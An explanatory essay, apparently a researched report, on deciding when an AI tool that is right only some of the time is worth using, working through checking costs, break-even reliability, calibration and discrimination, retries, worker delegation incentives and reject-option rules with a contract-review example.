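# When an AI tool that is right only some of the time is worth using, and how to tell which cases to trust

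## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Many AI tools do a job well on some cases and badly on others. A program that finds payment terms in contracts, drafts replies to customers or repairs software may usually give a usable result, but its wrong results are often worded just as confidently. Someone has to decide whether to use it, and on which cases. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged" because leading systems excelled at some difficult mathematics and programming but did poorly on simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. An average success rate doesn't show this unevenness, which can determine whether a tool is worth having.

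### Two tools that are right 60% of the time

Suppose an office must find the payment terms in 100 supplier contracts. Sixty follow a standard form, and lawyers negotiated the other 40 one by one. Anyone can tell from the first page which kind a contract is. The office can buy either of two tools, each of which gets 60 of the 100 contracts right. The predictable tool gets every standard contract right and every negotiated contract wrong. The erratic tool's failures fall at random across both kinds.

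An office with the predictable tool gives it only the 60 standard contracts, uses the answers unchecked, and leaves the 40 negotiated contracts to a clerk. No errors get through, and the clerk has 60 fewer contracts to read. With the erratic tool, the office can't divide the work this way. If it uses the tool's answers on the 60 standard contracts unchecked, it should expect about 36 to be right and 24 wrong, and it should expect the same from any other 60 contracts. To keep the errors out, someone must check all 100 answers and redo the 40 that are wrong. This can still save time if checking an answer is much faster than reading the contract from scratch, but the office can't tell from the success rate whether it is.

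Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using other software. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p* for that task, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task has the same accuracy but scores only 0.04. A high score alone does not make a tool safe to use unchecked, because a tool could fail on the same 40 contracts every time and, if nothing visible set those 40 apart, the office could not tell which ones it would get wrong.

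*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn a tool's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Workers hired online watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while an AI adviser judged which were defective. A worker who accepted the AI's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that supplied the correct answer and paid nothing. The share of workers who chose the best action rose steadily over the rounds when the AI failed only on one kind of object, such as small circles, but stayed near one half when it failed on 85% of one kind and 15% of everything else. Scores also fell when the boundary took two rules to describe instead of one.

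Workers may have struggled with the blurred boundary partly because they had less to gain from learning it. With a 15% error rate outside the bad kind, accepting Marvin's verdict there earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when the boundary was clean. The experimenters also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes the reported learning look better than it was. Still, people seem able to learn a simple, clean boundary from experience and to have much more trouble with a blurred one.

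Whether failures look random also depends on what information a person has. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases which differ for the model may look identical to the person, because the two work from different information. For example, the erratic tool might fail on every contract that came in as a poor scan. A clerk who sees only clean copies would call its failures random, but a colleague with the scans would not. A *reliability signal* is any fact about a case that someone has before checking the output and that helps predict whether the tool is right on it. The contract's form is one for the predictable tool, and scan quality would be one for the erratic tool.

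### Reliability and the cost of checking

*Reliability* is the share of cases in a stated body of work for which the tool's output is good enough to use, so it depends on the mix of cases. If next year's contracts are 30 standard and 70 negotiated, the predictable tool's reliability drops from 60% to 30%, even though the tool is the same. On standard contracts alone, it is 100%. A vendor's reliability figure applies to a buyer only to the extent that the buyer's cases resemble the vendor's.

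Engineers have long defined reliability in a similar way, as the probability that a system does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues, who recount this definition, argue that it can't yet be applied to AI agents in the same way, because the field hasn't agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the agents will face, or the conditions in which they will operate. An agent may run into any web page or request. They use the word more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An office that needs a tool for one job can settle these points more easily, because it can write down which answers it would accept, draw a sample from its own contracts, and keep to one version of the tool while it measures.

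*Checking cost* is the time or money needed to find out whether one output is right. It differs greatly between jobs: a programmer can sometimes test new code in a few minutes, but a second reading of an X-ray may take as long as the first. An explanation from the tool does not always make checking faster. Bansal and colleagues note that inspecting the explanation can take as much time as solving the task from scratch.

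People who check a tool's answers miss some of its errors. The *catch rate* is the share of errors they notice. If a clerk checks all 100 of the erratic tool's answers with a catch rate of 75%, the clerk finds 30 of the 40 errors and misses 10. These quantities, together with the cost of doing the work by hand and the cost of an uncaught error, determine the *break-even reliability*, above which using the tool costs less than doing the work without it.

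An error does more harm when nobody checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### Relying too much and too little

A person working with an imperfect tool can make two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, separates both from trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what people do, and someone may distrust a tool and still have to use it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how people will treat the tool's answers.

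The overall rate at which people accept answers is also weak evidence. A clerk might accept 60 of the erratic tool's 100 answers, matching its reliability exactly, but choose them blindly. On average, the clerk would accept 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and reject 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones. That makes 48 mistakes, compared with 40 if the clerk had accepted everything. The clerk's general level of confidence in the tool was accurate, but it didn't help, because whether each decision is a mistake depends on the particular answer being accepted or rejected.

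In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use, misuse and disuse of automation. Use means that an operator voluntarily switches an automatic system on or off. Misuse means over-reliance, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions; in writing on AI risk, the word often means malicious use instead. Disuse means neglect or underuse, which Parasuraman and Riley said was commonly caused by false alarms. False alarms multiply when designers ignore how rare the real event is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 readings, an alarm that catches every fault and goes off wrongly on just 1% of the other readings still produces about ten false alarms for each true one. Operators who learn to ignore such an alarm are responding to how often it has been wrong. The paper also defines a fourth term, abuse, which means that designers or managers automate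 a function without regard to the effect on the people around it. This encourages both misuse and disuse.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It is only one of several causes of over-reliance, since a clerk can check an answer carefully and still miss the mistake. Suppose the contract tool also flags unusual clauses. A clerk who strikes out a harmless clause because the tool flagged it makes an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice, while one who passes a ruinous clause because the tool didn't flag it makes an error of omission. Researchers count the two separately in experiments on automation bias. An office should do the same, because auditing only the flags that clerks acted on won't reveal the omissions.

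### Calibration and discrimination

Some tools attach a percentage confidence to each answer, which can serve as a reliability signal. This signal can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches actual success. If a tool is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it marks as 80% confident are right. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence figure ranks right answers above wrong ones.

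A tool that marks all 100 of its answers "60%" and is right on 60 of them is perfectly calibrated, but its marks don't help the office tell which answers to trust. The predictable tool might mark its answers on standard contracts 90% and those on negotiated contracts 80%. These figures are poor as probabilities, because the tool is right on all the standard contracts and none of the negotiated ones. But once the office has seen how past answers turned out, it can accept every answer marked 90% and give the rest to the clerk.

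Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its success rate, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 0. They usually measure discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

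| Confidence on the 60 right answers | Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.38 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With a record of past results, the office can replace each figure the tool states with the actual success rate for cases given that figure. This doesn't change how the cases are ranked, so it doesn't improve discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to estimate the chance that software repairs by a copy of the same model would work. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the repairs succeeded. A standard statistical correction, which also keeps the ranking, cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was 0.58, so the corrected estimates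 would still be little use for picking out the bad repairs.

Developers seem to have made more progress on calibration than on discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on a test of simulated customer service, but not on a test of general assistant work, such as web research, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A buyer told that a tool's confidence is "well calibrated" still needs its AUROC, which measures discrimination.

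Good discrimination lets users set a threshold. The tool handles the cases above it, and those below it go to a person, which is called *referral*. The tool's *coverage* is the share of cases it is allowed to handle, which is 60% when the predictable tool takes only the standard contracts.

### Before the run, or before the check

Knowing "in advance" which cases a tool gets right can mean two things. The office may know before it runs the tool, for example because the contract's first page shows a standard form. Or it may find out after the tool answers but before a person checks the answer, for example when the tool quotes a payment clause that a text search can't find in the contract.

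A signal that comes before the tool runs saves the cost of the run and lets a person start on the case at once. A signal that comes afterwards saves only the work of checking the answer, but it can be based on the answer as well as the case. The difference in cost is small for a tool that costs pennies per contract. But for an agent that works for hours, or that issues refunds and deletes files as it goes, a warning at the end may come too late.

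Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied both kinds of estimate for language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, without reference to any particular answer. P(True) is the probability that a specific answer the model has already proposed is correct. Models predicted both well, although P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

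The evidence is mixed on whether the later estimate is better, even though it rests on more information. On 100 programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that three models had AUROCs of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53 when they judged the task before any attempt, and 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51 when they had seen the finished repair. With so few tasks, differences of that size could be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the repair helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the confidence of the model that reviews it.

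Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in web research. In *Last Step Matters*, they had five models answer hard questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no signal halfway through exceeded 0.60. A figure from the middle of a run often concerned a line of search that the agent later abandoned. This result does not contradict that of Kaddour and colleagues, because they compared the end of a run with a separate judgement made before the start, while Li and colleagues compared the end with earlier points in the same run. To interpret a claim that a signal "predicts failure", a reader therefore needs to know when the researchers measured it and on what kind of work.

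### The order of the steps

The first step is to estimate what the work costs by hand, what a check costs and what an uncaught error costs. Sometimes these costs alone settle the decision. A tool whose answers cost very little to check can be worth using even if nobody can predict its failures, and a tool whose rare errors are ruinous may not be worth using even at 95% reliability. If the costs leave room for improvement, the next step is to look for a signal that separates good cases from bad early enough to act on it. The office then has to decide who sees which cases, what they see of the tool's answer and how much time they have, because a signal has no effect if the clerks ignore it. The last step is to test the whole arrangement on the office's own work, because the tool, the signal and the clerks can each do well when measured alone and still produce poor results together.

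## Working out whether the tool pays when you cannot tell good cases from bad

An office that can't tell a tool's right answers from its wrong ones has to treat them all alike. It can check every answer, use every answer unchecked, or do the work by hand. To choose, it needs to know the average cost per case of each option.

Suppose the office moves on to a harder batch of contracts that each take a clerk an hour by hand. Running the tool on one contract costs as much as 2 minutes of the clerk's time, and 40% of its answers are good enough to use. The clerk takes 12 minutes to check an answer and, if it isn't good enough, does the contract from scratch.

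### The cost of checking every answer

Let *a* be the cost of running the tool on one case, *v* the cost of checking its answer, *h* the cost of doing the case by hand, and *L* the cost of an error that gets through. All four must be in the same unit, which here is minutes. Let *p* be the tool's reliability and *d* the catch rate. Every case costs *a* + *v*. The tool is wrong on a share 1 − *p* of the cases. The clerk catches a share *d* of those errors and redoes the work at a cost of *h*, and each error the clerk misses costs *L*. The average cost per case is therefore:

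*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[*d*·*h* + (1 − *d*)·*L*]

We assume for now that the clerk's own work has no errors and that the clerk never rejects a right answer. If the clerk also catches every wrong answer, *L* drops out and the average time per contract is 2 + 12 + 0.6 × 60 = 50 minutes. That is 10 minutes less than by hand, even though the tool is wrong more often than it is right.

Setting the average cost equal to *h* and solving for *p* gives the break-even reliability:

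*p** = 1 − (*h* − *a* − *v*) / [*d*·*h* + (1 − *d*)·*L*]

When the clerk catches every error, this simplifies to (*a* + *v*)/*h*, which is 14/60, or about 23%. The table shows how the result changes when checking is slower or less thorough. In every row, the tool's reliability is 40% and hand work takes 60 minutes.

| Checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Cost of a missed error (minutes) | Average cost per case (minutes) | Break-even reliability |
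|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | none missed | 50 | 23% |
| 30 | 100% | none missed | 68 | 53% |
| 12 | 90% | 200 | 58.4 | 38% |
| 12 | 80% | 200 | 66.8 | 48% |

If a check takes 30 minutes, the same tool takes 68 minutes per contract and is not worth using. Even if the clerk catches every error, the tool saves time only when a check takes less than *p*·*h* − *a*, or 22 minutes. Missed errors can also turn a gain into a loss. If each missed error loses the office 200 minutes, the clerk has to catch at least 88% of the errors for the tool to be worth using. People often catch fewer than that, so the first row is a best case.

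Using every answer unchecked takes *a* + (1 − *p*)·*L* on average, which is 122 minutes here. Checking saves time as long as *v* is less than (1 − *p*)·*d*·(*L* − *h*). For a 12-minute check that catches 80% of errors, that holds until the tool is about 89% reliable. If a missed error wasted 2,000 minutes, checking would save time until the tool was about 99% reliable.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

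Clerks make mistakes too, and ignoring those mistakes understates the tool's value. Suppose a clerk working by hand gets one contract in ten wrong, and each of those errors also adds 200 minutes. Hand work then takes an average of 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 80 minutes per contract. With an 80% catch rate, the tool in the last row of the table averages 76.4 minutes, including the clerk's errors on contracts that have to be redone, so it is now faster than hand work.

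Other omissions make the tool look better than it is. A clerk who wrongly rejects one right answer in ten adds 2.4 minutes to the average case. Set-up and training also take time. If they take 100 hours and the tool saves 10 minutes per contract, the office must process 600 contracts to recover that time.

Checking time is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. In *The Futzing Fraction*, the programmer Glyph (2025) argues that people underestimate it and overestimate the success rate. They easily forget a ten-minute attempt that fails but remember one that saves four hours, and they may not notice that they spent six hours on failed attempts first. Language models also use an expert's vocabulary whether they are right or wrong, so the cues people use to judge a colleague's answer don't work. If a junior employee believes a wrong answer, a senior one may later spend hours fixing the resulting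 problems, and nobody records those hours as checking. Glyph relies on arguments and experience and has no measurements, but these are good reasons to time some checks before trusting a guess.

In the simplified break-even, (*a* + *v*)/*h*, the effort of checking relative to the effort of doing the task by hand matters more than either amount alone. The civic technology charity mySociety sorts tasks in a similar way in *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool for the job?* It recommends AI most strongly for work that takes a lot of effort to produce but little to verify, such as some programming. It advises having a person do work that is easy to produce but laborious to verify.

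If both are expensive, mySociety suggests breaking the check into smaller parts and automating some of them. It wanted to use a language model to collect the membership lists of British parliamentary groups from dozens of websites, but feared that the model would invent names, so it wrote code to test whether each extracted name appeared on the site. This test greatly reduces the work of checking, but it can't detect names that the model left out.

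### Trying again

When an answer is wrong, the clerk can reword the request and run the tool again instead of going straight back to hand work. Glyph's "futzing fraction" estimates whether this is worthwhile. In the letters used here, it is (*a* + *v*)/(*p*·*h*), where *a* includes writing the request, waiting for the answer and paying the vendor. If every try has the same chance *p* of success, a usable answer takes 1/*p* tries on average, at a total cost of (*a* + *v*)/*p*. The fraction divides this cost by *h*, and the tool saves time if the result is below 1.

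Glyph's example is a task that takes 45 minutes by hand. Each try with the tool takes 5 minutes to describe the task, 1 minute to run and 5 minutes to check. The average time with the tool, as a fraction of the time by hand, is 0.49 if a usable answer takes two tries on average, 0.73 for three, 0.98 for four and 1.22 for five.

For the contracts, the same reasoning gives 14/0.4 = 35 minutes per case, compared with 50 if the clerk gives up after one failure. The break-even reliability is still 23%. Each try takes 14 minutes and has a chance *p* of saving an hour, so if the first try is worth making, the next one is too, as long as *p* hasn't changed.

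But *p* usually falls after a failure, because the failure is evidence that the case is hard for this tool. Suppose the tool has a 70% chance of success on half of the contracts and a 10% chance on the other half, and the clerk can't tell the halves apart. The average is still 40%. But three-quarters of the first-try failures come from the hard half, so the second try succeeds only 25% of the time and the third only 16%. A second try saves 15 minutes of hand work on average and takes 14, so it is barely worth making. A third also takes 14 minutes but saves less than 10, so the clerk should stop after two. The average time per contract is then 49.4 minutes, instead of the 35 that the simple formula gives. If the tool always fails on the same 60% of contracts, retrying gains nothing.

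Later tries can also go better than the first. Glyph points out that a model may do better as the conversation gives it more to work with, and a person who sees what went wrong can write a better request. Glyph's formula averages over these differences. If *p* is the number of usable answers divided by the number of all tries, including tries on cases the clerk gave up on, the fraction correctly shows whether the tool saved time overall, but not when to stop trying. In the example with two halves, a clerk who allows three tries per contract gets a fraction of 0.77, so the tool saves time overall even though the third try loses time. To set a limit, the office needs separate success rates for second and third tries.

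Each retry is also another chance to accept a wrong answer. If a clerk catches 80% of wrong answers and each check is independent, making up to three tries at a contract the tool can't do carries a 49% chance of accepting a wrong answer. The futzing fraction leaves out this risk because it treats every check as perfect.

### When the worker decides how much to check

So far the catch rate has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on how hard the clerk looks, and the clerk may not want what the office wants. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A worker chooses a share *x* of tasks to delegate to the tool and an amount of effort *s*, from 0 to 1, to spend on checking its output. More effort raises both the catch rate *d*(*s*) and the checking cost *v*(*s*), but each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors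 than the last. The model also drops the assumption of perfect hand work: the worker's own attempts succeed with probability *q*. In the letters used above, the success rate and the cost of the work are:

success = (1 − *x*)·*q* + *x*·[*p* + (1 − *p*)·*d*(*s*)·*q*]

cost = (1 − *x*)·*h* + *x*·[*a* + *v*(*s*) + (1 − *p*)·*d*(*s*)·*h*]

A delegated task succeeds if the tool gets it right, or if the worker catches the tool's error and then does the task correctly. The worker gains a benefit from each success, takes a loss from each failure, and pays the cost. If the worker delegates everything and never makes mistakes when doing tasks by hand, the result is the same as the earlier formula, with *L* equal to the benefit plus the loss.

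For any fixed amount of checking, the worker's payoff is a straight line in *x*, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, except in an exact tie. Huang and colleagues prove that the worker always ends up in one of three patterns: working by hand, delegating with checks, or delegating without checks. A tiny difference in skill can move a worker from one pattern to another.

In the paper's numerical example, the tool succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort. By delegating without checks, the worker loses an average of 1.4 units per task from the lower success rate. A worker who is bad at spotting errors will therefore do every task by hand if a task takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort and delegate every task unchecked if it takes slightly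 more, so the success rate drops abruptly from 75% to 65% at that point.

A choice that makes sense for the worker may leave the employer worse off. If a task takes 2 units of effort by hand, unchecked delegation leaves the worker 0.6 units better off, but the employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and gets back only 0.6 from the saved effort. Their interests also differ on how much to check. Catching an error and redoing the task is worth 8.5 units to this worker (0.75 × 14 − 2) and 18.9 to the employer (0.75 × 26 − 0.3 × 2). The worker bears the whole effort of looking for errors and the employer bears less than a third of it, so even a worker who isn't lazy and doesn't trust the tool too much stops looking sooner than the employer would like.

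A more reliable tool can lower a worker's success rate. Suppose the tool's success rate rises to 70%, and a worker who is bad at spotting errors needs 1 unit of effort to do a task by hand. With the old tool, this worker did everything by hand and succeeded 75% of the time. With the new one, the worker loses only 0.7 units through extra failures by delegating without checks and saves 1 unit of effort, so the worker switches and succeeds only 70% of the time. An office that estimates its break-even reliability from a trial with carefully supervised clerks could therefore get an estimate that is wrong for the same clerks' ordinary work.

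Huang and colleagues vary several assumptions, and the basic result holds in each version. If delegating becomes steeply more burdensome as the share of work delegated grows, some workers delegate only part of it and the jumps become smoother. If workers overestimate the tool, the employer loses in more cases. If the employer can observe checking and pays workers for it, the employer loses in fewer. These are calculations about an idealised worker, so they don't show how often real offices lose money this way.

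The paper also fits the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases alone and with AI help. A reading counted as a success if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% of the cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. The AI alone succeeded on 36.8%. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but the difference between 39.5% and 36.8% is only one case out of 38. They present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, and the sample is far too small to show how well clinicians catch AI errors.

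### Is there a minimum reliability of 70%?

Research on automated warnings appears to offer a simpler rule. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 16 studies of diagnostic aids, systems that tell a person whether something is wrong. They concluded that aids less than roughly 70% reliable tended to leave people worse off than no aid. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe how Wickens and Dixon reached this figure and try to reproduce it.

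Wickens and Dixon analyzed 35 comparisons between working with an aid and working without one. In every study, people could see the raw data and knew or had learned that the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with a few scores of +2 or −2. The straight line they fitted to these scores against the aids' reliability crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

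Under this scoring, a large effect in a small study can score 0, because statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. Rein and colleagues instead measured the size of each effect, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, only some of which were among the original 16. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and differences in reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effects. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with the aid came from two studies by the same research group, on very similar tasks, so without those two studies there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

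In an earlier experiment by members of that group, alerts with 60% reliability helped pilots respond faster when the workload was low but made them much worse at noticing failures when it was high. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets on the ground and watch a set of gauges for system failures. Some pilots had no alerts, some had perfect ones, and the rest had 60% reliable alerts whose errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. When the workload was low, every group noticed every failure, and the 60% alerts cut the average response time from about 7 seconds to about 3. When the workload was high, pilots without alerts noticed 92% of the failures, while those with the 60% alerts noticed 42% if the errors were mostly false alarms and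 58% if they were mostly misses. The groups were small and there were only ten failures per pilot, so the percentages are rough.

An aid can do harm even though people are free to ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe wrote in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (2007) that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better without it. An aid can also take up attention that its user needs for something else.

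The measured reliability of a warning system also depends on how many uneventful moments researchers count as correct silences. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Its reliability was above their 65% threshold when they counted every correct silence and below it when they counted none.

A 70% reliability threshold is therefore a poor test for buying an AI tool. The aids in these studies pointed out things people could see for themselves, often while they were doing other work. A tool that drafts an hour's work replaces labour, and its break-even reliability depends on the costs in the formula. For the contract tool, the break-even point was 23% when checks were quick and perfect, and 53% when they were slow.

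### A success rate of 9% that pays

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 research problems and released solutions or progress on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, most results came from a single prompt and took about three hours of computing each. If the failed attempts took equally long, each success took about 32 hours of computing, including the failures.

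A reliability of 9% would be far too low for the contract tool, but it can be enough for an open research problem, which takes far longer to do by hand. Suppose a problem would take a specialist 1,000 hours, and running the model and checking the answer together take the equivalent of 5 hours of the specialist's time. If the check catches every error, the break-even reliability is 0.5%. But many of these were problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve, so nobody was going to redo the model's failures by hand. In such cases, the office should replace *h* with *B*, the value of a success. With a perfect check, the attempt is worth making if *p*·*B* is greater than *a* + *v*.

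This works only if someone can find the successes among thousands of attempts with little effort. For many of the papers, a computer can do that. A mathematician or an AI model can write out a proof in full detail in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step against basic logical axioms. The kernel has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in the others, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The same article describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could read it, but the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in the proof within a day.

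About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 AI-generated math manuscripts came with machine-checkable proofs, according to therandomarchivist (2026) in *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*. To check the others, a specialist has to read the argument, which can take weeks. OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain problems, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, and Mowshowitz notes that they came from a group without Lean proofs.

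A machine check covers only the code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and found that the proof in Lean code did not match the one in the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), also in the Hindustan Times. But a reader who trusted the paper because the code had passed would have been relying on an unchecked argument.

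The money and time also come from different people. OpenAI paid for the computing, but mathematicians outside the company do much of the work of reading the unformalized papers. A release can therefore take little of the company's money and time even if the total, including that reading, is large. An office has the same problem when one department runs a tool and another has to check its output, so it should include both departments' time in *a* and *v*.

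## What it is worth to know in advance which cases the tool gets right

When the clerk catches 80% of errors and each missed error adds 200 minutes of work, using the contract tool on every contract takes 66.8 minutes per contract, compared with 60 by hand. The same tool can be worth using if the office knows something about each contract beforehand and handles contracts differently based on what it knows.

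Suppose the office knew in advance which 40% of contracts the tool would get right. It would use the tool's answers for those without checking them, at 2 minutes each, and give the rest to the clerk, at 60 minutes each. The average would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 60 = 36.8 minutes. Without this knowledge the office would do every contract by hand, so the knowledge saves 23.2 minutes per contract.

Real signals sort cases less accurately. Suppose half of the contracts are short, and the tool is right on 70% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones, so it is still right on 40% overall. A wrong answer adds an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 88 minutes, because the clerk catches 80% of errors and redoes the work in 60 minutes, while each missed error adds 200. Using the tool on a short contract and checking the answer therefore takes an average of 14 + 0.3 × 88 = 40.4 minutes. The clerk does the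 long contracts in 60 minutes each, which brings the average over both kinds to 50.2. Sorting by length thus saves 9.8 minutes per contract compared with giving them all to the clerk, whereas using the tool on every contract lost time. To reach the same average without any signal, the tool would have to be right on 59% of contracts.

Those 9.8 minutes are also the most time the office should spend per contract on getting the signal. Counting pages takes almost no time, but a signal that took a clerk 10 minutes per contract would not be worth getting. If the office gets the signal only after running the tool, the averages rise to 38 minutes with perfect knowledge and 51.2 with the rough signal.

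A signal that changes no decision is worth nothing. If the tool were right on 45% of short contracts and 35% of long ones, the office would still do both kinds by hand. A signal is also worth less when the tool is already worth using without it. If the clerk caught every error, using the tool on everything would take 50 minutes, and sorting by length would only reduce that to 46.

### By hand, checked or unchecked

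Let *q* be the probability that the tool is right on a particular case, given what the office knows about it. The earlier cost formulas apply to a single case once *q* replaces *p*. Using the tool and checking its answer beats hand work when *q* is above the break-even reliability, which is about 48% here. Skipping the check is cheaper than checking when

(1 − *q*)·*d*·(*L* − *h*) < *v*

Here that means 112(1 − *q*) < 12, or *q* above about 89%. So the clerk should do a case by hand if *q* is below 48%, check the tool's answer if *q* is between 48% and 89%, and accept it unchecked if *q* is higher. Huang and colleagues use a similar quantity, which they call the verification surplus, to work out how much effort a worker will put into checking.

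Both cut-offs depend on the cost of a missed error:

| Cost of a missed error (minutes) | By hand if *q* is below | Unchecked if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 32% | 63% |
| 200 | 48% | 89% |
| 500 | 69% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 99% |

If a missed error wastes no more time than redoing the contract would take, checking is pointless and there is only one cut-off. As missed errors waste more time, the upper cut-off rises because a check prevents a larger loss, and the lower one rises because the clerk misses a fifth of the errors. If the clerk caught all of them, the lower cut-off would stay at 23% however large *L* became. When a missed error wastes 2,000 minutes, the office shouldn't use this tool even on a group of contracts where the tool is right 85% of the time.

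In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two such cut-offs for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the first, test between the two, and treat without testing above the second. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this derivation assumes a test with fixed accuracy. Many tests give a graded result, and the best place to divide positive from negative depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Ignoring this makes testing look less useful than it is. The contract formula has a similar weakness because it fixes the catch rate and the checking time. A clerk who adapted the check to the case would probably find it worth checking over a wider range.

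In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for language models. A quick automatic check gives each answer a score, and a slower check, such as a person's inspection, settles whether the answer is right. If the scores are calibrated, one of the best policies always uses two thresholds. It rejects answers with low scores, accepts those with high scores and sends the rest to the slower check. But if nobody ever checks the answers with high scores, nobody finds out when those scores stop being trustworthy. Their method therefore sends a small random share of the confident cases to the slower check as well. The office should do the same with contracts above 89%.

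A person can follow the rule without trusting the tool in general. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if an AI shares a person's goals, it is rational to prefer its choice on every possible problem only if the person would defer completely to its expectations. Handing over one kind of decision can be sensible under much weaker conditions.

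### Chow's rule and the error-coverage curve

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could decline to read one, and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the resulting rule, which is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for a rejection as a fraction of the penalty for an error. This fraction can differ from case to case.

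Once the tool has run on a contract, rejecting its answer means an hour of hand work and accepting a wrong one loses the office 200 minutes, so *c* is 0.3 and the office should accept answers that are more than 70% likely to be right. For a long contract that takes 100 minutes by hand, the threshold drops to 50%. Chow's rule only allows the office to accept or reject an answer. Adding the option to check it creates the middle zone, which includes cases on both sides of Chow's threshold.

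*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two main reasons to reject a case. One is ambiguity, where the training data covers this kind of case but the tool still can't settle it, for example because the input lacks the deciding facts. The other is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. A filter that examines cases before the tool runs usually detects only novelty, because detecting ambiguity generally requires the tool's output.

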